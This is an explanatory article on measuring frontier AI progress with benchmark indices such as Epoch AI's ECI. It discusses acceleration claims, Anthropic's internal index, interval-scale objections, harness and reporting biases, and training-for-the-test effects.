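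Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early data and checked how well the fit predicted the next six months. The report used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three were best described by one line for non-reasoning models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several smooth curves also did well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or has kept accelerating.

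WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because it gives AI models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train AI models on huge numbers of problems. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

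Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation either. The first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. In the scores Epoch AI used for its September 2026 trend, the non-reasoning frontier rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. These early scores have wide intervals, but they suggest that non-reasoning models had also started to improve faster.

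The trend has predicted later scores reasonably well. It implied a frontier score of 165.8 for mid-September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra had 166. For November 12 it gave 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, published on November 11, is just below the top of that range. The high score might mark the start of faster progress, but it comes from one AI model, and Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian method a week before.

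### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a private version of the index to watch for acceleration in its own work. Anthropic first described it in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report released with the model's announcement in April 2026. The index covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and the private benchmarks, so the two sets are only loosely linked, and Anthropic says its scores aren't comparable with the public ECI.

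To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes only its AI models that advanced its own frontier, uses the best setting for each, and fits one line before a break point and another after it. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding AI models marked the break. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page summarizing the system card, lists the slopes.

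| Break at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 is much less certain than it looks because only one AI model, Mythos Preview, came after Claude Opus 4.6, about two months later. If Mythos Preview's score were 4 points lower, the later slope would fall to about 43 and the ratio to 2.8. Anthropic says it has few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the score has large error bars, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower it.

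The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* treats the result as a possible sign of a lasting change. Its title matches the steepest slope, since two months at 67.4 points a year give the same gain as 8.6 months at 15.7. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* offers some outside support for a jump in cybersecurity. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead.

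Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and the system card asks whether AI itself had doubled the pace of progress. It accepts that the trend had bent upwards but gives four reasons for concluding that AI was not the cause:

- Staff attributed the gains to human research, done without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are confidential.
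- The slope reflects the work that produced Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier AI models.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
- Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

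The public can't check the first reason, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. The second is about timing and doesn't rule out that AI played a part. The third depends on a survey figure whose meaning is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it unclear. On one straightforward reading, the effect would be the same as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now. If that reading were right, the post's author would expect powerful AI much sooner. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier AI model.

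By November 2026 the assessment had changed. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's AI models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated it. Anthropic then announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future AI models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The slope of an index could not have shown whether the threshold had been met, because it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of people and computing power.

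### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

All these speeds and ratios are based on the assumption that the ECI is an interval scale, on which one point represents the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI ability has this property.

Suppose the best AI model scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, which looks like acceleration. Taking their square roots gives 3.2, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.3, which looks like a slowdown. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, so a ranking alone can't show whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

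The distances between AI models on the ECI come from the assumed S-shaped curve, although a straight line fits the scores about as well. The method also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the data would determine only the order of the models.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for charting overall progress. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so even replacing the scores with ranks would leave the chart looking much the same. A more serious problem is that people write benchmarks to separate the current AI models, so the tests change as the models do.

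Suppose AI models gain 10 points in reasoning and 4 in knowledge every year. An average in which a quarter of the tests are about reasoning rises by 5.5 points a year. If reasoning tests later make up three quarters, the average rises by 8.5 points a year. Progress then appears to be about 1.5 times as fast, although the models are improving at the same rate as before. The ECI is more complicated than an average, but a change in the mix of benchmarks can affect its apparent pace in the same way.

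Lewis thinks this might explain the acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The apparent speed-up might therefore come from the decision to "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". In Lewis's analysis of the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks.

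METR's time horizon might share the problem. Its task collection combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and measured progress speeds up at about the point where AI models have solved the short tasks and start solving the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate AI models more sharply, even steady improvement would appear to speed up there. The agreement between METR and the ECI would then be weaker confirmation than it seems.

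Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. Even if newer benchmarks have steeper slopes, the ECI could still measure ability correctly, because the fit allows for different slopes. WeirdML's steady trend fits Lewis's prediction, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that doesn't change over time, but Epoch AI's explanation predicts the same trend. Ho and colleagues' simulations can't help decide between the two explanations, because they made benchmarks harder at a constant rate regardless of how the AI models performed. A better test would track the same kinds of benchmark before and after 2024, but few of them can measure AI models from both periods.

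Even a perfect interval scale would measure success on benchmark questions, which may not rise in proportion to usefulness or intelligence. METR, for example, estimates time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings. The ECI's nearly straight line and METR's exponential curve show much the same history on different axes.

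Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear in theory and that a change in its slope shows faster or slower progress. But it also says that the slope itself has no absolute meaning and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For instance, when the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, close to the 4.5 points in Ho and colleagues' formula.

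The reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because comparing slopes from different years requires a point to mean the same thing at every level. The scale also conflicts with many users' impression that GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 did on GPT-3. Ho and colleagues estimate that the later gain may have been twice as large as the earlier one. They suggest that frequent releases in between made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that sparse data make the early estimates unreliable. Lewis argues instead that the distances never measured impressiveness.

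### What the order alone can show

Several conclusions hold even if we trust only the order of the AI models. The best models have kept improving, and new ones have taken the lead more often than they used to. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Stretching the scale would not change how long each model led. But the length of a lead also depends on how many developers are competing and how often they release AI models. A company that splits one big improvement into ten small releases will produce a burst of new leaders even though progress is no faster.

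Measuring the delay between two developers also requires only the order of their models' scores and the release dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an ECI of 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to score at least that high, had come out a little over four months earlier. Uncertainty in the scores makes the order uncertain too. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the delay could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

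Stretching the ability scale also wouldn't change estimates of how much less compute it takes to match an earlier AI model, if they come from directly comparing models of equal ability. Only the less precise of Ho and colleagues' two methods does this, and its range is 2 to 400. The link with time horizons also holds within the range of the data, because stretching the scale would change the formula but not the time horizon it gives for each AI model.

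A forecast of the next ECI score can be useful even if the scale's steps aren't equal, since it predicts a number that Epoch AI will later publish. But equal steps are necessary for the claims that the pace of progress doubled in 2024, or that Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. Smoothly stretching the scale could turn a straight trend into one that gradually steepens, though it couldn't produce a sharp corner, and 17 frontier models are too few to reliably distinguish a corner from a curve.

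## What the methods share, and when scores can be compared

Plackett-Luce rankings, BenchPress, model embeddings and the ECI come from different fields, but they fit closely related formulas. They also depend on scores that many people measured in different ways. Some of the errors caused by these differences in measurement are larger than the methods' own typical errors.

### One formula with different terms

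The relationship is easiest to see in logits. Taking the logit of both sides of the ECI's formula gives

logit(expected score) = α_b × C_m - α_b × D_b

As the first section noted, the first term alone forms a table of rank one, and the second only shifts each benchmark's column. For example, WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For an AI model with an ECI of 140, the first term is 11.2 on WeirdML and 29.4 on ARC-AGI. For one with an ECI of 150, it is 12.0 and 31.5, so both rows are in the proportion 8 to 21.

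BenchPress standardizes each benchmark's logits before fitting. Undoing that step gives its prediction in ordinary logits, where mean_b and sd_b are the mean and standard deviation of the benchmark's measured logits:

logit(predicted score) = mean_b + sd_b × a_m + sd_b × (u_m · v_b)

The first two terms have the same form as the ECI, with the AI model's offset, a_m, in place of ability and sd_b in place of the slope. But sd_b measures the spread of a benchmark's scores and isn't estimated by fitting a curve, so it depends on which AI models were tested. If only similar frontier models were tested, sd_b is small even if the benchmark's true curve is steep. The last term, which has rank two, can partly correct for this and also allows AI models to have different strengths.

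Model embeddings apply the formula to individual questions. In IrtNet, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly are α_q · θ_m - β_q, where α_q is a vector for the question, θ_m is a vector for the model, and β_q is a single number for the question. If the vectors have one entry each, this is the ECI's formula for a single question. Each additional entry can raise the rank by one. The four-axis index uses the same form for whole benchmarks and adds a minimum score to account for guessing.

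Plackett-Luce drops the terms for items altogether. For a pair of AI models,

logit(chance that A finishes above B) = ability of A - ability of B

where ability is the logarithm of the weight. An item's difficulty cancels when two AI models answer the same item, but its slope doesn't. If the item has a slope of 2, the right-hand side should be twice as large. Plackett-Luce has no slopes, so it treats an item that separates strong and weak AI models sharply in the same way as one that barely separates them.

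The methods also differ in how they measure errors, so a mistake in the data can be trivial for one method and serious for another. A score of 99% instead of 95% is a difference of 4 points in the least-squares version of the ECI. In BenchPress, it's a difference of 1.65 logits, about the same as between 50% and 84%. In a ranking, it matters only if it changes the order.

| Method | Input | Output | Main assumption | Minimum data | Best use |
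|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce (ONEBench) | order of AI models on each item | one weight per AI model | two AI models have the same odds against each other on every item | a chain of wins from every AI model to every other | ranking on mixed metrics |
| BenchPress | one score per benchmark | predictions of missing scores | the logits have low rank | 15 scores per AI model and 8 per benchmark in the main version | deciding which benchmarks to run |
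| Model embeddings | right and wrong answers, text of items | chance of success on a new item | similar texts make similar demands | thousands of items for training, then about 128 answers from a new AI model | choosing an AI model for each query |
| ECI | one score per benchmark | one ability per AI model, one difficulty per benchmark | a single ability and an S-shaped curve | four scores between 10% and 90% per AI model, and benchmarks that share AI models | comparing AI models from different years |
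| Multidimensional IRT | benchmark scores or single answers | several abilities per AI model | strong abilities make up for weak ones | about 100 AI models in the studies so far | finding out what a test measures |

### The same test, run differently

A harness is the software that puts a benchmark's questions to an AI model and grades the answers, and the choice of harness can change a model's score considerably. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. Correcting for guessing lowers those scores to 52% and 32%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the corrected scores would imply abilities about 8 ECI points apart, which is seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

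Most differences are smaller. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the variation between repeated runs with identical prompts at 1 to 3 points, because AI models usually choose their words partly at random. Averaging over many benchmarks evens out this random variation, but not the bias from a harness that consistently favors one developer's models.

Sometimes two results share a name but measure different things. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. On the same text, Llama 2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 if the calculation divides the total error by the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and 8.8 if it divides by the number of words. For OPT-6.7B, the two figures are 10.9 and 12.3. The ratio varies between models, so no fixed conversion works.

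Batzner and colleagues also reran three AI models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the published ones, item by item. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed. On a reasoning test, the published answers from Pythia, an open AI model, were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A third test, which asks whether two database records describe the same thing, could not be compared because the software had selected different items. The setup was the same, but the order of the rows had changed. Total scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

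Agents' scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets an AI model use tools and work through a task in steps. On CORE-Bench Hard, the same change of scaffold substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Subtracting a fixed number of points for a favorable scaffold would therefore not make such results comparable. It would be more accurate to estimate ability separately for each combination of AI model and scaffold.

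The same choice arises with reasoning effort. Epoch AI takes an AI model's best score on each benchmark, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab enters each setting separately, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose one setting per AI model, usually the one its developer features. A model's best scores may come from different settings, so perhaps no single setting could produce them all. Taking the best also inflates scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four equally good settings will be about 2 points too high on average. Entering each setting separately avoids these problems but leaves fewer scores per entry. A developer's featured setting may be too expensive for most customers.

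If enough AI models have taken the same benchmark with two harnesses, a statistical model could estimate the average difference between the harnesses and correct for it. None of the methods in the table does this. The Bayesian ECI gives less weight to benchmarks with inconsistent results, but it sets a noise level for each benchmark rather than for each source of scores, so a developer's score on a given benchmark counts as much as an independent one.

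### What developers publish

In a chart of the filtered BenchPress table, about four in five scores come from the AI model's own provider, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos also write that roughly half of the scores they kept come from outside the provider. The two figures may refer to different stages of filtering. The rule for resolving conflicts between sources also favors providers. When several sources reported a score for the same cell, Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked release announcements first and leaderboards last, so they used an independent result only if no announcement, report or model card had one.

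To gauge the effect of selective reporting, suppose an AI model's results scatter around its expected scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, about the typical error of the ECI's fit. If the developer publishes only the half that look best relative to expectations, the published scores will be about 8 points too high on average. For scores near the middle of a curve with a slope of 0.1, that raises the model's estimate by roughly 3 ECI points. The published scores would also scatter less than the full set, so the estimate would look more certain than it is.

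One possible remedy is to lower the estimate for an AI model with few published scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, use such an adjustment so that their ability estimates reflect statistical reliability as well as performance. They studied the technical reports of 117 AI models released between January 2025 and April 2026. To estimate an AI model's ability, they multiplied its win rate by a factor that depends on how many benchmarks it reports:

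ability = win rate × (log(1 + n) / log(1 + N))^(1/4)

Here n is the number of benchmarks with a score for that AI model, and N is the number of benchmarks available, 157 in their data. The factor is 0.93 for an AI model with 40 scores and 0.83 for one with 10.

This would be too weak a deterrent to hiding a bad result. Suppose an AI model has 40 scores and beats none of its rivals on one of the tests. If every test has the same number of rivals, leaving out that result raises the model's win rate by 2.6% and lowers the factor by less than 0.2%. The formula also penalizes a small company that couldn't afford to run more tests.

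Independent testing, which Epoch AI partly relies on, is a better remedy because the developer doesn't choose which results to report. Developers could achieve something similar by announcing a list of tests before running them and then publishing every result.

### Missing scores are not random

Even honest developers leave a pattern of gaps, because they stop running old tests. Of the 117 AI models that Zhu and colleagues studied, 56 had a published score on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 10 had one on GSM8K and 4 on the coding test HumanEval, both standard tests a few years earlier. Older AI models rarely have scores on new tests. As a result, only a small number of scores link AI models from 2023 with those from 2026, and many of these scores are close to 0% or 100%, where they carry little information.

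How much this matters depends on why each score is missing. If a developer skips GSM8K because every recent AI model gets nearly full marks, a method that estimates ability and difficulty together can still work, provided its curve is right, because the gap depends on the model's general ability, which can be estimated from its other scores. If the developer ran the test and withheld a surprisingly poor result, the score is missing because it was low. Every method in the table will then predict too high a score, since the poor result couldn't be predicted from the other scores.

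This also affects how far to trust the published error rates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding published scores, so its median error of 4.6 points applies to published scores. The scores that are actually missing disproportionately involve unpopular AI models, unpopular tests and results that nobody wanted to publish. The usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that every score is equally likely to be missing, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that these patterns violate that assumption.

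A direct check would be to choose empty cells at random, run those tests and compare the results with the predictions. Even a hundred cells would give a useful estimate of the error. This check would cost far more than hiding known scores, but much less than filling the table.

### Counting one test twice

A fit to benchmark scores usually counts each benchmark once, whatever its length. Splitting a benchmark in two and entering the halves separately can therefore double its influence without adding information. Suppose an AI model scores 80% on a coding test and 40% on a mathematics test, and both tests have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. The least-squares estimate is the ability at which the predicted score equals the average of 60%, or about 149. If the coding test is split into two equally difficult halves and the model scores 80% on each, the average becomes 66.7% and the estimate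 rises to about 152.

The Bayesian ECI corrects for this only in some cases. When a test is split in half, each half has twice as much variance from chance. If chance explains all the scatter around the curve, each half gets about half the influence of the original test, so together they count about the same as before. But if AI models scatter around the curve because some are unusually good at coding, shortening the test hardly changes the scatter, and each half keeps most of the original influence. Because the likelihood treats the two results as independent evidence, together they count for more than the original test. Splitting a test could also help an AI model reach the minimum of four informative scores.

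ONEBench avoids this problem because it counts items, and the number of items stays the same however they are grouped. But duplicate items still get extra weight.

New editions of old tests are the most common near-duplicates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one column for each family of benchmarks and one row for each AI model. They used scores from other versions only to fill gaps, and only when the scale was the same. This reduced their table from 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks to 181 and 304 before they applied any minimum number of scores. Some near-duplicates remained, and their list of the ten most useful cheap benchmarks included both the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an annual mathematics contest. They interpret the second edition as reducing noise rather than measuring anything new.

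Merging versions of a benchmark can also distort the estimates if the versions differ in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues combined successive versions of LiveCodeBench, a coding test that regularly adds problems, assuming they were equally difficult. If later problems are harder, newer AI models will look worse than they are. A compromise is to keep a separate difficulty for each version but give all the versions together the weight of one benchmark. This wouldn't help with tests that have different names and authors but measure the same thing, because that overlap can be detected only from the correlations between their scores.

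### Guessing and faulty questions

The S-shaped curve in its basic form runs from 0% to 100%, while real tests often have a narrower range. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their original formula. Guessing raises the floor, and questions with wrong answer keys lower the ceiling. A more general curve is

expected score = floor + (ceiling - floor) × sigmoid(α × (C - D))

If 6% of the questions on a four-option test are faulty in a way that prevents a good AI model from getting credit, the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 94%. An AI model whose ability equals the test's difficulty then scores 59.5%, halfway between the two, instead of 50%. With a slope of 0.1, the basic curve would place that model almost 4 ECI points too high. It would place an AI model that guesses every answer 11 points below the test's difficulty, no matter how weak the model was. In practice, fitting the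 curve would change the slope and difficulty to reduce these errors, but it couldn't remove them at every ability level because the curve has the wrong shape.

The ceiling matters most for the best AI models. With a floor of zero, a score of 93% is 2.6 logits above the midpoint if the ceiling is 100% and 4.5 logits above it if the ceiling is 94%. With a slope of 0.1, the difference is 19 ECI points.

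Epoch AI now rescales scores before fitting, which removes the bend in the curve if the floor and ceiling are right. Rescaling also magnifies other errors, so a 5-point error becomes 6.7 points on a four-option test and 8.8 points on the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1-3, where the ceiling was 57%. BenchPress takes the logit of the raw percentages. Standardizing each benchmark corrects for its average and spread but leaves the bend.

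Someone has to check the questions to find faulty ones, but results on individual questions can narrow the search. If strong AI models get a question wrong more often than weak ones do, it may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

### Training for the test

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the benchmark's questions, which is cheating, or on similar tasks, which usually isn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied training on similar tasks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their examples include adding exercises with instructions and answers to the training data, and choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark scores.

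They tested 56 open AI models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had further training as assistants. To compare older and newer ones fairly, they fitted this formula:

score = r + α × max(0, log C - c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computing used in training, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for AI models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ, the number of interest, is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

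Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every AI model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, apparently because the newer ones had already had similar training. The remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

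Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers gave the extra training to copies of older AI models. The copies gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and it disappeared when all the models had more of the same training. In the other, the researchers changed how they asked the questions. On the science test ARC and on HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the harness checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. A large advantage appeared when the harness listed the options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the harness switched from letters to the likelihood of each answer. Practice at multiple-choice questions would explain this pattern, while memorization of the test questions would not easily do so.

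After equal preparation, AI models also moved in the rankings, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU (at most 16) and 7.7 on GSM8K (at most 21). The apparent progress since November 2023 at a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

This is a problem for estimates of how fast training methods are improving, which depend on comparing AI models at equal computing power. It matters less for the claim that the best AI models are improving, since developers have also used much more computing power. The result also doesn't prove that the newer methods taught nothing else, because extra training can hide a real difference by giving the older AI models a skill that the newer ones had acquired in a more general form. A user who won't train the AI model further benefits from its practice at solving mathematics problems, but mostly not from its practice at choosing a letter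 from A to D.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If uneven preparation makes benchmarks disagree, equal preparation should bring their rankings closer together. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 AI models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, then tested that copy on unseen questions from the same benchmark.

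After the training, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12% on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The change was largest for some apparent outliers. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without answer options, had an average tau with the other benchmarks of only 0.23 before the training and 0.74 after it.

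The general factor also became stronger. The first principal component explained 70% of the variance before the training and 86% after it. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. So at least for these models, some of the variation beyond the first component reflected what each model had been trained on rather than a fixed set of separate abilities.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the extra training had simply made the AI models alike. They ranked the base models, before any extra training, by how well each predicted recent text from Wikipedia, arXiv and StackExchange. That ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after the training, so the agreement reflects something that was already there. For AI models that had been trained as assistants, the average tau was only 0.51, probably because that training makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

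The choice of benchmarks and AI models may have exaggerated the agreement. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks on which the training behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the AI models failed to improve. The AI models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will rank the largest of these above the smallest. Unlike an ordinary leaderboard, the method measures what an AI model could do after specialized training, which matters to a company choosing a model to adapt but not to somebody who will use it as it is.

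*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) makes a theoretical case for equal preparation. It models benchmarking as a game in which developers choose how much to train for a test. The paper proves that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, which means some developer can always do better by changing its training while the others keep theirs the same. With equal preparation, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks AI models by their underlying quality.

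Equal preparation is hard to apply to the AI models that people most want to compare, because many developers don't let outsiders retrain their best models. Many newer benchmarks also have no training questions. Equal preparation could still help place open models on a common scale.

The problem may also be worst for open models, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. This could affect Epoch AI's own comparison of open and closed models. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months, since January.

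*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the team that runs WeirdML, compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the true gap would be nearly eight months. Tuning to public tests would explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that testers, to keep their private questions secret, often use outside companies to run the open models, and some of those companies may run them badly. The WeirdML team says that it, METR and Epoch AI choose these companies carefully, which makes this explanation less likely for their own tests.

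### A shared record of results

Several of these problems would be easier to measure if researchers could see how each score was produced. Batzner and colleagues have built a common file format and a public database for this, both called Every Eval Ever. A record can include who ran the test, which AI model and settings they used, how they calculated the score, and the model's answer to each item. Converters translate results from three widely used harnesses, including HELM, into the format.

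By May 4, 2026, the database held more than 200,000 benchmark results for 22,235 AI models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results are still extremely sparse, since even 200,000 with no repeats would cover only about 0.4% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They are also concentrated, since five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models.

The database keeps contradictory results. For example, it stores both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores as valid records, along with the reason they differ. An analyst can use such pairs to estimate how much a harness changes scores, or repeat a fit with only independent results to see whether the ranking changes. With item-level answers, researchers can also remove duplicate questions, check that two AI models took the same test, and fit Plackett-Luce or IRT to results from different sources.

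As a demonstration, Batzner and colleagues fitted a single-ability IRT model to answers from GPQA Diamond, JudgeBench and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game. The Wordle items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, which suggests that the game will remain useful after GPQA Diamond is saturated. This comparison assumes that the same ability determines performance on both word games and graduate-level science questions.

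The main weakness is that most contributors never recorded the details, and a common format can only show that they are missing. The company or service that ran the AI model is unknown in 98% of the results. If each of the 31 source formats counts equally, only 23% of records give the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Contributors also don't have to include item-level answers.

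Sharing results is still much cheaper than repeating the tests. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents, repeated runs and human graders.

### How strong the links have to be

Two scores on the same benchmark are directly comparable if both AI models were tested on the same version under similar conditions and the gap is too large to be chance. On a 200-item test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to miss the same items, so a 3-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

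Scores on different benchmarks are comparable only through AI models that took both, and the number of shared models determines how precise the comparison can be. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1 and actual scores near 50% differ from the curve by about 10 points. Each score then locates an AI model to within about 4 ECI points. One shared AI model gives the difference in difficulty between the tests with a standard error of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. With k shared AI models and independent errors, the standard error is

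5.7 / √k

The link between two tests has a standard error of 2.8 points if they share four AI models and 1.1 points if they share 25. If two tests share no models and are connected only through a third test, the errors of the two links combine. Two links with standard errors of 2.8 points each have a combined standard error of 4.0 points, which is more than three months of progress at the 2026 rate. Scores near 0% or 100% weaken the links further.

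Adding more AI models that took both tests doesn't help if their errors are all in the same direction. If every developer uses a favorable harness on the newer test, that test will look too easy, and an AI model that took it under neutral conditions will look too weak. The most useful new data would therefore come from one team running a dozen AI models from different years on both old and new tests, with the same harness and settings. By the formula above, twelve AI models with scores in the middle of the range would link two tests to within about 1.6 ECI points.
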